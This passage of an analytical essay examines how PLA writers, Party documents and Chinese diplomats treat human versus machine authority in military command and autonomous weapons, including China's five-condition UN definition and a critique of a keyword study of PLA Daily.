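Serving officers accept about half of the arms-industry forecast, though they were not replying to Zeng or Wu. In the Japanese original of his survey, Iida summarises PLA writing as placing unmanned systems at the centre of combat while people withdraw from the front to the rear, where they keep the strategic decisions and the command of campaigns. Officers who write this way accept something close to Zeng's empty battlefield but reject his AI cluster, at least above the tactical level. CNA also found that most Chinese authors on the subject keep people in command.

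The navy's newspaper, People's Navy, had reason to promote unmanned weapons after Xi called in 2022 for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". It ran a series explaining the idea to sailors, which included an article by Zhao and Su (2024) that an American naval institute translated under the title *Dominating the Battlefield*. Xi's phrase commits the PLA to building such forces, but not to removing people from war.

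Major General Ding Xiangrong, a senior official in the Central Military Commission's General Office, spoke at the Xiangshan Forum the day before Zeng. He was a much better guide to policy than Zeng, and his goal was to "narrow the gap" with the most advanced militaries through information and intelligent technology. In the passages that Allen quotes, he did not predict battlefields without people.

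Some military writing challenges the idea of an empty battlefield more directly. In July 2021, PLA Daily (2021) published an article that gave equal attention to unmanned combat and ways of defeating it. The article treated unmanned forces partly as support for an army's other troops. Its example was Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan attacked Armenian air defences and ground troops with drones, and Armenia fought back with its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles. Soldiers have to operate shoulder-fired missiles, so drones gave troops on the ground a new task, at least in that war.

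Other Chinese writers doubted that China was ready. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, some by PLA officers, about the obstacles to developing and deploying military AI. By Zeng's forecast, autonomous weapons should have been on their way to becoming commonplace in those years.

The clearest objection from a serving officer came in March 2026, when the defence ministry's spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, warned against giving algorithms the power of life and death and against giving AI too much influence over decisions in war. He was answering a question about the American military's use of AI in Venezuela and Iran, which gave him good reason to put the point strongly. In that answer he did not say what the PLA's own weapons are allowed to do.

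## Military academies on command shared by officers and machines

Jiang warned against giving AI too much influence over decisions in war, but he didn't say how much would be right. Writers at the PLA's academies had been trying to answer that since about 2018. Their most common answer, Iida found, was that officers and machines will decide together, combining the machine's fast, tireless calculation with the officer's greater creativity and flexibility. Dong Jianmin called this "human-machine collaborative decision making" and expected it to become the main method of command. Others wrote of "joint" or "mixed" decisions, and Iida took the varied terms as a sign that the writers had not agreed on who should do what.

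Academy researchers also wrote about the software. Zhang and Cao (2018), at the National Defense University, wrote in *Military Intelligent Decision Support Systems Based on Deep Learning* that deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, offered a new way to build decision-support systems. Du, Han and Xu (2018) were at the Army Command College in Nanjing, which Kania had given as Chen Hanghui's affiliation. In *Intelligent Technical System of Land Battlefield Command and Control*, they set out the technology that land commanders would need to gain an advantage in information, cognition, decision and action, four areas close to the steps of Boyd's loop.

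### Who does what, from sensing to adjusting

Suppose a brigade has orders to capture a bridge. Its headquarters must find out what is guarding the bridge, work out what the reports mean, draw up plans, choose one, carry it out and change it when something goes wrong.

Machines do nearly all the sensing. Drones, radars and satellites send the brigade more reports than its staff can read, and Iida mentions no author who wants an officer to check each one. According to CNA, Chinese writers expect AI to speed up the whole loop, starting with how intelligence is collected and transmitted. In May 2021 PLA Daily (2021) printed estimates of the loop's length in successive wars: about three days in the Gulf in 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, drones that could find and strike a target had cut it to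 almost nothing. The same article dismissed decisions based only on a commander's experience as "dull and slow". But people flew many of the drones over Nagorno-Karabakh by remote control, so even a very short loop can include a person.

Assessment is harder to divide between officers and machines. Software can count the tanks near the bridge, but some may be inflatable decoys. Li Minghai would give machines the computation and leave officers the high-level decisions that call for some artistry. Judging whether an enemy is bluffing seems to require both computation and artistry. Several PLA Daily authors warned in 2019 that AI works within conditions set in advance, so it may handle surprises poorly or accept false information planted by an enemy. These warnings are a reason to have an officer question the machine's assessment before anyone plans around it.

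Once the headquarters has a picture of the battlefield, the machine drafts plans. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), a Finnish comparison of Chinese and Russian military writing, describes the usual scheme, in which the commander sets broad objectives, the system offers several plans, and the commander picks one and develops it further. Dong wanted the system to play a more active role by prompting commanders to decide as the situation changed. Officers would still make the decisions, but the prompts would influence when they made them.

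In this scheme the officer chooses the plan, but how much he really decides depends on how the software selects the plans it shows him. Suppose it compares four plans for the bridge by adding up hours and casualties, counting each casualty as a set number of hours. It then shows him the two plans with the lowest totals.

| Plan | Hours needed | Expected casualties | Total if one casualty counts as 3 minutes | Total if one casualty counts as 30 minutes |
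|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assault | 4 | 60 | 7.0 hours | 34.0 hours |
| Flank attack | 9 | 25 | 10.3 hours | 21.5 hours |
| Night crossing | 14 | 10 | 14.5 hours | 19.0 hours |
| Encirclement | 20 | 4 | 20.2 hours | 22.0 hours |

If the machine treats one casualty as equal to three minutes of delay, it shows the commander the direct assault and the flank attack. At thirty minutes, it shows him the night crossing and the flank attack, and ranks the direct assault last. If an engineer fixed the rate years earlier, the engineer has ruled out half the plans before the commander sees any. A commander who sets the rate himself, or who can call up the rejected plans, keeps much more of the decision, though "the machine proposes and the officer chooses" could describe either arrangement.

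These authors most readily let machines act alone in execution. Zhou Xiaocheng and Gao Dongming expected unmanned systems to search for targets, tell friend from foe and attack precisely without help. Chai Shan described algorithm-controlled swarms of drones that organise themselves, adapt and communicate with one another. Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao thought unmanned forces would carry out some missions jointly with troops and others independently, so that machines would become partners instead of servants. At the bridge, the commander would approve the attack, and the drones would divide the guns among themselves.

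Yuan Yun and his two co-authors at the Academy of Military Sciences give the most specific conditions for letting machines make command decisions. They would let command systems choose targets and permit attacks in air, missile and network defence, because machines react much faster than people, unless political sensitivity, a special objective or a complex environment calls for an officer. All three of their examples are defensive, so their argument applies less clearly to an offensive operation such as a drone attack on a bridge.

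The exceptions are also hard to apply. Someone has to notice that a case is sensitive before the system fires. An officer can do this in advance, for example by switching off automatic fire beneath an airline route. But if an airliner strays off its route during a missile attack, she may not have time to notice, and the machine will in effect decide whether the case is sensitive. "Complex environment" could describe almost any battle, so commanders could use it to keep nearly every decision for themselves or could ignore it, depending on how cautious they are.

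When the plan goes wrong, machines again do part of the work alone. Li Minghai's "cloud brain" is a network central to command that links scattered units and gathers their information. After a cyberattack, it quickly reconfigures itself and continues making decisions. Moving troops is more of a shared task. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviews PLA Daily's theory articles from 2023, including some whose writers expected AI to predict how a battle would develop and suggest new deployments. On that model, the network at the bridge could reroute its own messages but would need human approval to move a battalion.

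In a January 2020 article in PLA Daily, Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen predicted that command would no longer be clearly divided between officers and machines. They wrote that command systems had so far been external tools for the human brain, but would become an extension of it. Human and machine would fuse into a "command brain" (指挥大脑) that makes joint decisions. It would then be difficult to tell which of the two had made a decision, or whom to blame for a mistake. But a week earlier, Xu and Yang had published a companion article with Fu Wanjuan about what would not change in intelligentized warfare. Iida lists it among the texts that stress the importance of people, so quoting only the later article would misrepresent Xu and Yang's views.

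### Why keep the officer at all

The writers agree more about which work officers should keep than about why. Some base their case on ability. Li Minghai gives officers and machines the work each does better, which explains how he could later imagine strategic decisions made without people. His reason for keeping the officer would disappear if neural networks acquired the judgement they lacked in 2019.

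Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces argued in April 2019 that machines cannot surpass human creativity, thought and flexibility, so people will remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare" and keep their central place in Boyd's loop. PLA authors already had some reason to doubt this prediction, because AlphaGo had beaten people with tactics they had never seen. Takagi found that some authors in 2023 had abandoned the premise that machines cannot surpass people. They argued that AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders, noting that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, had learned to win without studying human play and that AI had outscored 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam. Exams and board games have clear rules and right answers, so these results are weak evidence about war, but they are evidence against the claim that a machine can only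 repeat what people have taught it.

Yuan and his co-authors argue that people ought to make the final strategic decision however much AI improves. No advance in technology would refute this position, because it is about who should have authority, not who is more capable. It therefore protects the human commander's role much more strongly than anything in Li's or Wang's articles, at least at the strategic level. At the tactical level, they reason from ability, as Li and Wang do, and give machines the authority to fire.

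An author can support shared command today and still expect machines to take over later. Takagi found one view in PLA Daily that AI will first improve human decisions, then help plan whole operations, and finally dominate battlefield decisions. Puranen and Kukkola describe a 2021 work by Hu and Sun that gives rough dates for a similar sequence. In a stage that peaks by 2030, AI would handle routine work such as intelligence analysis. Around the 2050s, autonomous drones and small swarms would increasingly fight without their commanders in the loop. In the distant future, AI would design and run operations itself.

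Academy authors may also be more enthusiastic than the people who would use the systems. The Japanese scholar Asano Ryo, whom Iida cites, found PLA theorists keen on intelligentized warfare and practitioners more cautious. Iida saw no sign that the PLA was forming new units or deploying weapons on the assumption that such a war was coming. He expected the PLA to keep debating the idea while concentrating on winning informatized wars.

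### The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*

The National Defense University's textbook carries more authority than any of these signed articles and is more restrained than most of them. Wuthnow noted that it still uses the term "informationized local wars". Puranen and Kukkola cite it among the sources that place intelligentization in its earliest phases, and they found no official estimate of when intelligentization will fully arrive. If the university expected machines to take command soon, its textbook would presumably tell the senior officers who study it when to prepare.

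The evidence that Puranen and Kukkola report from the textbook is also more about unmanned weapons than machine decisions. The textbook traces the American military's growing use of drones since the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and finds that drones came to carry out a third of the military's strikes. In those wars, American crews chose the targets and fired the missiles from a distance. The trend therefore supports the forecast that soldiers will leave the front line, which most academy authors accept, but it is little evidence of whether officers will stop approving attacks.

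Mayer gives the most direct account of the human role in command. In his reading, the textbook presents war as dependent on machine intelligence and "human–machine collaboration", and treats AI as inseparable from the Party's leadership of the armed forces. He writes that AI is meant to speed up centralised decisions, not to delegate autonomy. If he is right, the textbook is further from the idea of a battlefield singularity than Yuan's article is, because a centralising commander would use AI to see more and give more of the orders himself.

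Mayer gives no page numbers for the textbook and quotes nothing from it about who would approve an attack. For the point about centralised command, he cites the American scholar Taylor Fravel instead of the textbook. His claim about centralisation is plausible because it fits what Kania wrote in 2017 about the PLA's habit of concentrating authority at the top, but it would be unwise to rely on it heavily without seeing the Chinese wording.

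### What foreign analysts concluded

On 1 August 2024, the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), which trains soldiers and writes the army's doctrine, released *Operational Environment 2024-2034*, its forecast of major wars over the next decade (U.S. Army, *New operational environment study focuses on large-scale combat operations*). TRADOC's intelligence staff wrote that China's leaders worry about corruption in the PLA, "especially at the lower levels", and therefore want to take "the individual soldier" out of decisions as far as possible and rely on guidance from machines. The staff contrasted this with the US Army, which treats war as more of an art and often leaves decisions to junior leaders.

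TRADOC makes the claim in part of one sentence and gives no Chinese source for it. The claim is also less clear than it seems, because a soldier who follows a machine's guidance still carries out the task himself. He loses some judgement, but the machine doesn't necessarily gain the authority to fire. TRADOC makes the claim mainly about the lowest ranks, so it is weak evidence about generals.

Press coverage broadened the claim from a remark about junior soldiers to a description of how China intends to fight. Inside Telecom's *Chinese Intelligentized Warfare Grows Stronger* quoted the sentence but dropped "especially at the lower levels" without marking the cut. It then said that China favoured autonomous systems in attack and minimised human involvement "to avoid errors and corruption".

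Other passages in TRADOC's document suggest otherwise. According to the document, China is funding research on teams of crewed and uncrewed systems because people and machines work better together than either does alone. The PLA is also training officers to adapt and be more creative, and it has created two kinds of non-commissioned officer, one for traditional leadership and one for technical work. It would be strange for the PLA to spend money on teaching sergeants to lead if it meant to remove them from decisions, as TRADOC's sentence implies. A large army could use software to supervise the soldiers it distrusts while it trains better ones, but the document doesn't make that argument.

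The Chinese texts support part of TRADOC's reading but contradict its explanation. Yuan and his co-authors want machines to take over some low-level decisions, including permission to fire, and Li Minghai imagined going much further. But the writers in Iida's survey cite speed, the volume of data, cost and the danger to soldiers as reasons, and Iida reports none who cites corruption. Embarrassment is unlikely to fully explain this omission, since PLA media had published the "five incapables" criticism of the army's own commanders. Machine guidance in combat would also do little to stop a sergeant from selling fuel or a recruit from paying for a promotion. The leadership may have made the argument in secret documents, but TRADOC doesn't cite any.

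Iida and CNA conclude that Chinese writers favor keeping people in charge. Iida found a "firmly entrenched view" that people should have the final say at the higher levels of command, although he added that the debate was continuing. Their conclusion is better supported than TRADOC's because it rests on many named Chinese texts. But it can mislead readers who overlook the words "higher levels", because under Yuan's scheme an officer could keep every strategic decision and still have no part in deciding whether a missile battery fires.

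American government documents also disagree with one another. The Pentagon's annual report of December 2024 described the PLA as working on human-machine collaboration, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). *Three Dates, Three Windows, All DOTMLPF-P*, a paper on the website of TRADOC's intelligence staff, describes AI spreading through the PLA's weapons and "throughout the military decision-making process", which would also be true if every system only gave advice. Kania (2025) writes in *Command Confrontation* that the PLA sees AI, above all in command decisions, as a chance to challenge the military dominance of the United States and NATO. Both camps could accept this claim, because the PLA would see the same chance whether it wanted to replace its generals or to make them faster and better informed.

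Foreign readers have mistaken personal theories for Chinese policy before. Takagi's *New Tech, New Concepts* gives the example of *Unrestricted Warfare*, which two Chinese air force colonels published in a personal capacity in 1999. China never adopted it as strategy, but an English edition carried the subtitle "China's Master Plan to Destroy America", and journalists and policymakers believed the claim. Yuan, Li and Wang also wrote under their own names, so their articles cannot show what China's leadership wants, even where the articles agree with TRADOC.

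## Party policy and China's diplomatic position on human control

Since 2017 the leadership's documents have committed the PLA to developing intelligent weapons and systems, but their main passages on the subject don't say whether a person or a machine should decide to use force. Chinese promises of human control come from diplomats and defence ministry spokesmen, who address foreign governments and the press.

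### What the leadership has endorsed

Xi made military intelligentization Party policy at the 19th Party Congress in October 2017. In his report, he told the PLA to speed up the development of military intelligentization (加快军事智能化发展) and, in the same sentence, to get better at joint operations that rely on networked information systems. He did not predict how fast combat would become or mention machines making decisions.

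The 2019 defence white paper includes the prediction that intelligentized warfare is beginning to appear. According to Toyo Keizai, this is thought to be the first official use of the term. The sentence describes a general trend in war and does not mention what authority machines should have. An officer could therefore have quoted it to support either automatic air defence or better maps for human commanders.

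The Central Committee's 2020 formula, the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, is about how to build the armed forces and doesn't mention how much authority machines should have. Software that spots targets for a tank counts as intelligentization whether the gunner or the software then fires. Defence ministry spokesperson Chen Xi repeated the formula on 7 August 2026, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported, without saying who would make decisions.

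Chen was commenting on a study session that the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held on 30 July. At these sessions an expert lectures, the members discuss the subject and Xi gives instructions. Sun Zheng of the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office lectured on modernizing the armed forces during the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Intelligent technology was a small part of it. In the official Xinhua account, which Science and Technology Daily carried, Xi told the PLA in one sentence to make more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology, develop its networked information systems and "gradually" build an intelligentized military system. The account does not mention machine authority over decisions, but it is a summary, so Xi may have said more.

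Xi also demanded that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command", as translated in *China's Xi urges modernization of national defense, armed forces* (Gokce, 2026). The slogan is much older than military AI and concerns the loyalty of soldiers, so it should not be read as a rule against machine command. Leaders who worry this much about obedience might distrust a machine that nobody can overrule, or they might like it because it has no political ambitions.

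In the published account, Xi spoke about both corruption and unmanned technology but did not connect them. His remedies for corruption were investigations, political education and closer supervision of major projects. TRADOC claims that Chinese leaders want machine guidance because they distrust corrupt soldiers, which would lead one to expect Xi to link the two subjects.

That month, Xi also told a different audience that AI should be kept under human control at all times, a call that China Military Online used to headline a video from the World AI Conference. He was speaking about AI in general. His public remarks on unmanned weapons did not mention human control.

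In 2019, PLA Daily published both Li Minghai's and Yuan Yun's views on strategic decisions. It could do so partly because the Party had no public position on the question for either writer to contradict. The secret strategic guidelines may contain one.

### The five conditions for a banned weapon

China has been much more specific at the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. Governments hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, and a group of government experts does most of the work. China proposed a definition there in 2018 and set it out again in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It would ban "unacceptable" weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

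- Lethality: it carries "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
- Autonomy: there is an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, people have "no way to terminate the operation".
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- Evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands what it can do to a degree "exceeding human expectations".

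China suggests banning only weapons that have all five characteristics. The paper describes the list as "not limited to" these five, which could narrow the ban even though the phrase seems to broaden it. If a weapon must meet every condition to be banned, adding a sixth would exempt more weapons.

China says an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control, meaning that people can use it safely and reliably and can suspend it at any time. The weapon must also comply with the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions.

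Suppose a drone circles above a road for two hours, looking for tanks. When its software recognises one, it dives and explodes without asking anybody. An officer can recall it by radio until it dives. The drone is lethal and selects its own target, but China's ban would not cover it, because the ban applies only to weapons that meet all of its conditions. One condition is that humans cannot end the operation, and here the officer can. The drone also attacks only tanks and learns nothing new in flight. Under the 2022 paper, it would be an acceptable weapon if the recall order works and the software can reliably tell a tank from a bus.

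Removing the safeguards one at a time shows how far a designer would have to go before the ban applied:

| Version of the drone | Conditions it meets | Does the ban cover it? | Is it "acceptable"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks tanks and obeys a recall order | Lethality | No | Yes, if it reliably spares civilians |
| Attacks tanks and has no radio | Lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination | No | No, because nobody can suspend it |
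| Attacks anything that moves and has no radio | All except evolution | No | No |
| Attacks anything that moves, has no radio and teaches itself unforeseen functions | All five | Yes | No |

Two of these drones fit neither the paper's "unacceptable" category nor its "acceptable" one, and the paper has no rule for them. The drone that attacks anything that moves would still be illegal to use near civilians, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. But a new ban that leaves out this drone would add little to those laws.

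An enemy could also change a drone's category in mid-flight by jamming its radio, because the officer could then no longer recall it. The paper doesn't specify whether an officer still has control "at any time" if an enemy can block his orders. Designers could preserve human control by programming the drone to fly home when it loses contact, but then anyone with a jammer could defeat it. An army that expects heavy jamming therefore has a strong reason to let the drone continue its mission.

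The test for an acceptable weapon also depends on whether people can stop it, not on how long they have to think. The ship's officer with nine seconds for each incoming missile can suspend her interceptors at any time, though she can't judge each launch. The machines that Chen Hanghui's commanders supervise are too fast for them to follow, but could pass the same test if they had a working off switch. China's position at the UN is therefore compatible with a battlefield singularity.

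The definition also leaves out most of what PLA authors write about command. China wants the talks to focus on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload", so a planning program falls outside both categories. The AI cluster that Zeng Yi thought might one day dominate the command structure would also fall outside them, even if it sent thousands of people into battle.

### Whether China meant to restrict so little

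Gerald Mako of Cambridge University argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the position suits Beijing and carries little risk. A weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, so the ban does not cover many autonomous weapons that China is developing. Some of these might fail to distinguish civilians from combatants in a crowded setting. In practice, he writes, China's idea of human control is closer to on-the-loop supervision than to approval of each attack.

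Mako also notes that when a weapon has a lot of autonomy and only "appropriate" human involvement, it is harder to say which commander answers for an unlawful killing. China has joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review new weapons for legality, but it reveals very little about its reviews. Mako adds that the other major powers are hardly more open.

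China gives several reasons for its approach in the 2022 paper:

- Much of the technology is also useful for civilian purposes, and the broader the discussion becomes, the harder it will be for governments to agree on anything.
- The convention's purpose is not to ban all conventional weapons.
- Autonomy outside the "killing chain", for example in a reconnaissance drone, raises no humanitarian concern.
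- Autonomy at some links of the chain need not make a weapon indiscriminate, so a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to peaceful technology.

The links China lists are the four steps of Boyd's loop. PLA theorists want AI to speed up the loop, while China's diplomats use the same steps to argue that a weapon can still be acceptable when a machine takes over some of them.

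China also cites the treaty's protocol on blinding lasers as a model. On this view, a narrow ban on weapons nobody should build is worth having, even if it affects few existing ones. Chinese delegates have also defended the definition in private. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who interviewed some of them and found that they did not consider it narrow. The delegates thought that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in the United States.

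The delegates may well believe this, but lack of oversight is only part of the definition. An American weapon that nobody could stop would still fall outside the ban if it selected its targets carefully or if its software did not change after launch. Mako reads the text correctly, and China openly admits that it aims to protect its "legitimate defense capabilities". It is harder to establish whether China chose the five conditions to shield particular weapons, because the paper names none.

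The draft under discussion in Geneva uses a broader definition. It concerns systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention and calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report carried by bdnews24 (2026). The circling drone identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, so it would fall under the rules even with a recall order. In a paper on the August version of the draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) pointed to a prohibition on using weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. That prohibition would probably rule out the drone that attacks anything that moves, whether or not it could learn.

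### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Xi and US President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is more specific than any of the Party passages on intelligentization, because it reserves a particular decision for people. Yuan and his co-authors had taken the same position in 2019, when they ruled out machine control of weapons capable of large-scale killing.

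The two leaders probably gave up little. A Party that concentrates military authority at the top has no obvious reason to let software start a nuclear war. The statement is not a treaty, has no means of verification, and applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose AI warning software mistakenly reports a hundred incoming missiles, ten minutes from impact. A president who orders retaliation has made a human decision, as the statement requires, but he has relied on the software's false report and had almost no time to check it.

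The statement also does not cover conventional weapons, so an army could leave every nuclear decision to people and still let a circling drone choose which tanks to attack.

### What officials said in 2026

In March the defence ministry applied the principle of human control to ordinary weapons. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, said all "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He did not define "relevant" or control. If he meant control as the 2022 paper describes it, the circling drone would meet the requirement.

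But Jiang's warning about AI's excessive influence on decisions in war went further than the 2022 paper, since it could apply to command software that carries no weapon. Of these official statements, it comes closest to addressing the battlefield singularity. Jiang was answering a journalist who had asked partly about the US Department of War's demand that technology companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI. He also opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance". China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, had taken much the same position in December 2021 when he presented China's position paper on military AI in Geneva. SCMP reported that Li had told great powers in particular to show restraint.

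The timing made China look better in comparison with the United States. At the expert group's session shortly before Jiang spoke, the American delegation had refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the peace organisation WILPF. Jiang could endorse "human control" without changing China's position, since China had used the term in its 2022 paper.

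He repeated the point on 24 September, again when asked about American military AI. In remarks published by Sina Finance, he said that people must lead in military uses of AI and that weapons must always be under human control and operate within international rules. He left out the word "relevant" this time, but a short reply to a journalist is weak evidence that the policy had broadened. Eight days earlier, the defence minister, Dong Jun, had opened the Xiangshan Forum with a call for risk assessment and shared rules. In the passages quoted in The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*, Dong did not address who should control a weapon.

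Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, made the most systematic statement of the autumn on 8 October, when he gave the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying that people must remain "the ultimate responsible actors". "Differentiated regulation" fits the 2022 paper's division between unacceptable and acceptable weapons. It would let China support human control in every case and still argue for lighter rules on a weapon that can be recalled.

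China has been more cautious when voting on resolutions and signing declarations. The same month, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia were among five that voted against it, and China was among nine that abstained, as it had on a similar resolution in 2025. In The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde called China's stance a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China and the United States also both declined to join an international declaration on responsible military AI. An analyst named Jin, cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, gave an unofficial explanation for China's refusal, attributing it to vague principles and the fear that the framework would entrench Western technological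 dominance.

China says it supports a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe", which Mako takes to mean once governments agree on definitions and scope. China partly controls whether that happens, since its own definition is among those in dispute and the convention's members decide by consensus. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the members' meeting that November, called the convention the most appropriate forum for the subject and asked for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. It did not restate the five conditions, but that is not evidence that China had tightened or abandoned them.

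The consensus process produced some movement in 2026. The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in the UN transcript of a preparatory meeting. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to develop an international instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA (not the American research organisation), attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. China, like every other member, could have blocked the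 agreement but did not. The experts now have until late 2028 to settle whether an officer who can recall a drone but never approves its target has enough control over it.

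## PLA Daily on the human commander, 2018 to 2026

While China's diplomats told foreign governments that people must control weapons, PLA Daily printed a similar assurance at home. Most of its readers are serving soldiers and armed police, according to the translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article the newspaper published in January 2025. Its contributors often write that machines may sort data and draft plans, but the commander makes the final decision. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) measured how often they write this.

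### Counting the affirmations

Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, searched the full text of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He used Chinese search terms for AI, command and Party control to select about 57,000 of them, or two in every five. He then searched these for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming human authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine. His examples of such wording are "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" and "human-in-the-loop".

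Affirmations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim concludes that the more PLA Daily writes about intelligent warfare, the more often it says a person must be kept at the end of the chain. That is true of the raw numbers, but PLA Daily was also writing far more about AI.

| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
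| Linking AI to command | Not given | Not given | Roughly threefold |
| Affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Affirmations per 100 articles mentioning AI | 4.7 | 6.1 | 1.3-fold |

At the 2018 rate, the paper would have printed about 117 affirmations in 2025. Growth in AI coverage therefore accounts for two-thirds of the increase, and the remaining 36 articles come from a higher rate of affirmation. That rate rose modestly, from 4.7 to 6.1 per 100. If each article were an independent draw, a gap that large between two years would occur by chance about one time in ten.

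Articles that link AI to command are a better comparison than articles that merely mention AI, because someone reporting on a drone that carries rations has no reason to discuss who commands. If articles linking AI to command tripled while affirmations of human authority rose 3.4-fold, the share affirming it rose by about an eighth, for example from 30 in every 100 in 2018 to about 34 in 2025. But the tripling is only approximate, so the share may not have changed at all.

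The counts are therefore good evidence that PLA Daily has kept giving the assurance, but weak evidence that it has become more insistent about it. This persistence still matters because growing enthusiasm for AI could have displaced the assurance and, as Lim points out, did not.

### What a keyword search can miss

Lim's method could count an article that predicts people leaving the loop as an affirmation of human authority. Such an article will probably contain the phrase "human in the loop" in its description of people's current role. The mistake is easier to make in Chinese than in English. Common phrases for a person in, on and out of the loop are 人在回路中, 人在回路上 and 人在回路外, which differ only in the last character. Writers also use the first four characters alone, 人在回路, to mean "human in the loop", and a search for them finds all three phrases.

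Some invented sentences show what can go wrong:

| Sentence | What its author expects | Does it contain wording like Lim's examples? |
|---|---|---|
| "A human must stay in the loop for every strike." | An officer approves each strike | Yes |
| "Air defence will go from human in the loop to human out of the loop." | Machines fire by themselves | Yes |
| "The Pentagon promises to keep a human in the loop." | Nothing; the author is reporting an American promise | Yes |
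| "The swarm picks its targets, and the commander decides when to recall it." | An officer supervises | Yes |
| "No algorithm should choose who dies." | People keep the decision to kill | No |

Lim's rule that the wording must explicitly favour the human over the machine may exclude the second and third sentences. His essay doesn't list the Chinese terms or report checking a sample by hand, though he offers the article-level counts on request. He warns that the numbers measure how often PLA Daily frames an issue in a certain way and can't replace interpreting each article.

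Mistakes of this kind would distort the trend only if they became more or less common over time. They may have become more common, because writers who discuss autonomous weapons need human-in-the-loop vocabulary. If about a quarter of the 2025 affirmations were mistakes and none of the 2018 ones were, the rise in affirmations per 100 AI articles would disappear. A reader of Chinese could check this in a few days by reading the 198 articles from those two years.

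The counts also can't separate tactical from strategic decisions. Yuan Yun and his co-authors reserve only some decisions for people, while Wang Ronghui kept people at the centre of the whole loop, but each article would probably count as one affirmation. Lim reports that the paper's writers on autonomy usually describe commanders who delegate within limits and can still intervene. By that description, an officer with nine seconds to veto each interceptor has "final authority".

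Lim gives no matching count of articles that expect machines to take over decisions. He writes that PLA Daily repeats its assurance "whenever" it discusses AI and command, but the newspaper also printed Li Minghai's prediction that machines might make strategic decisions without people. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, published in India in January 2026, describes an internal debate about how far to use AI. It also reports that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut to make up for missing combat experience. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, takes much the same view of China's use of AI. Lim, however, found almost no support in PLA Daily for the idea that machines should make up for weak commanders.

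Nothing appears in PLA Daily without institutional approval, so Lim treats the repeated assurance as evidence of the PLA's commitment, not of what officers privately believe. I think that is reasonable. A single signed article commits the PLA to little, but contributors have repeated this message in hundreds of articles over eight years, which suggests that the Commission wants officers to hear it. The commitment is to a general principle, though, and officers who agree on it can still disagree about who should fire a missile.

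### A year of theory articles

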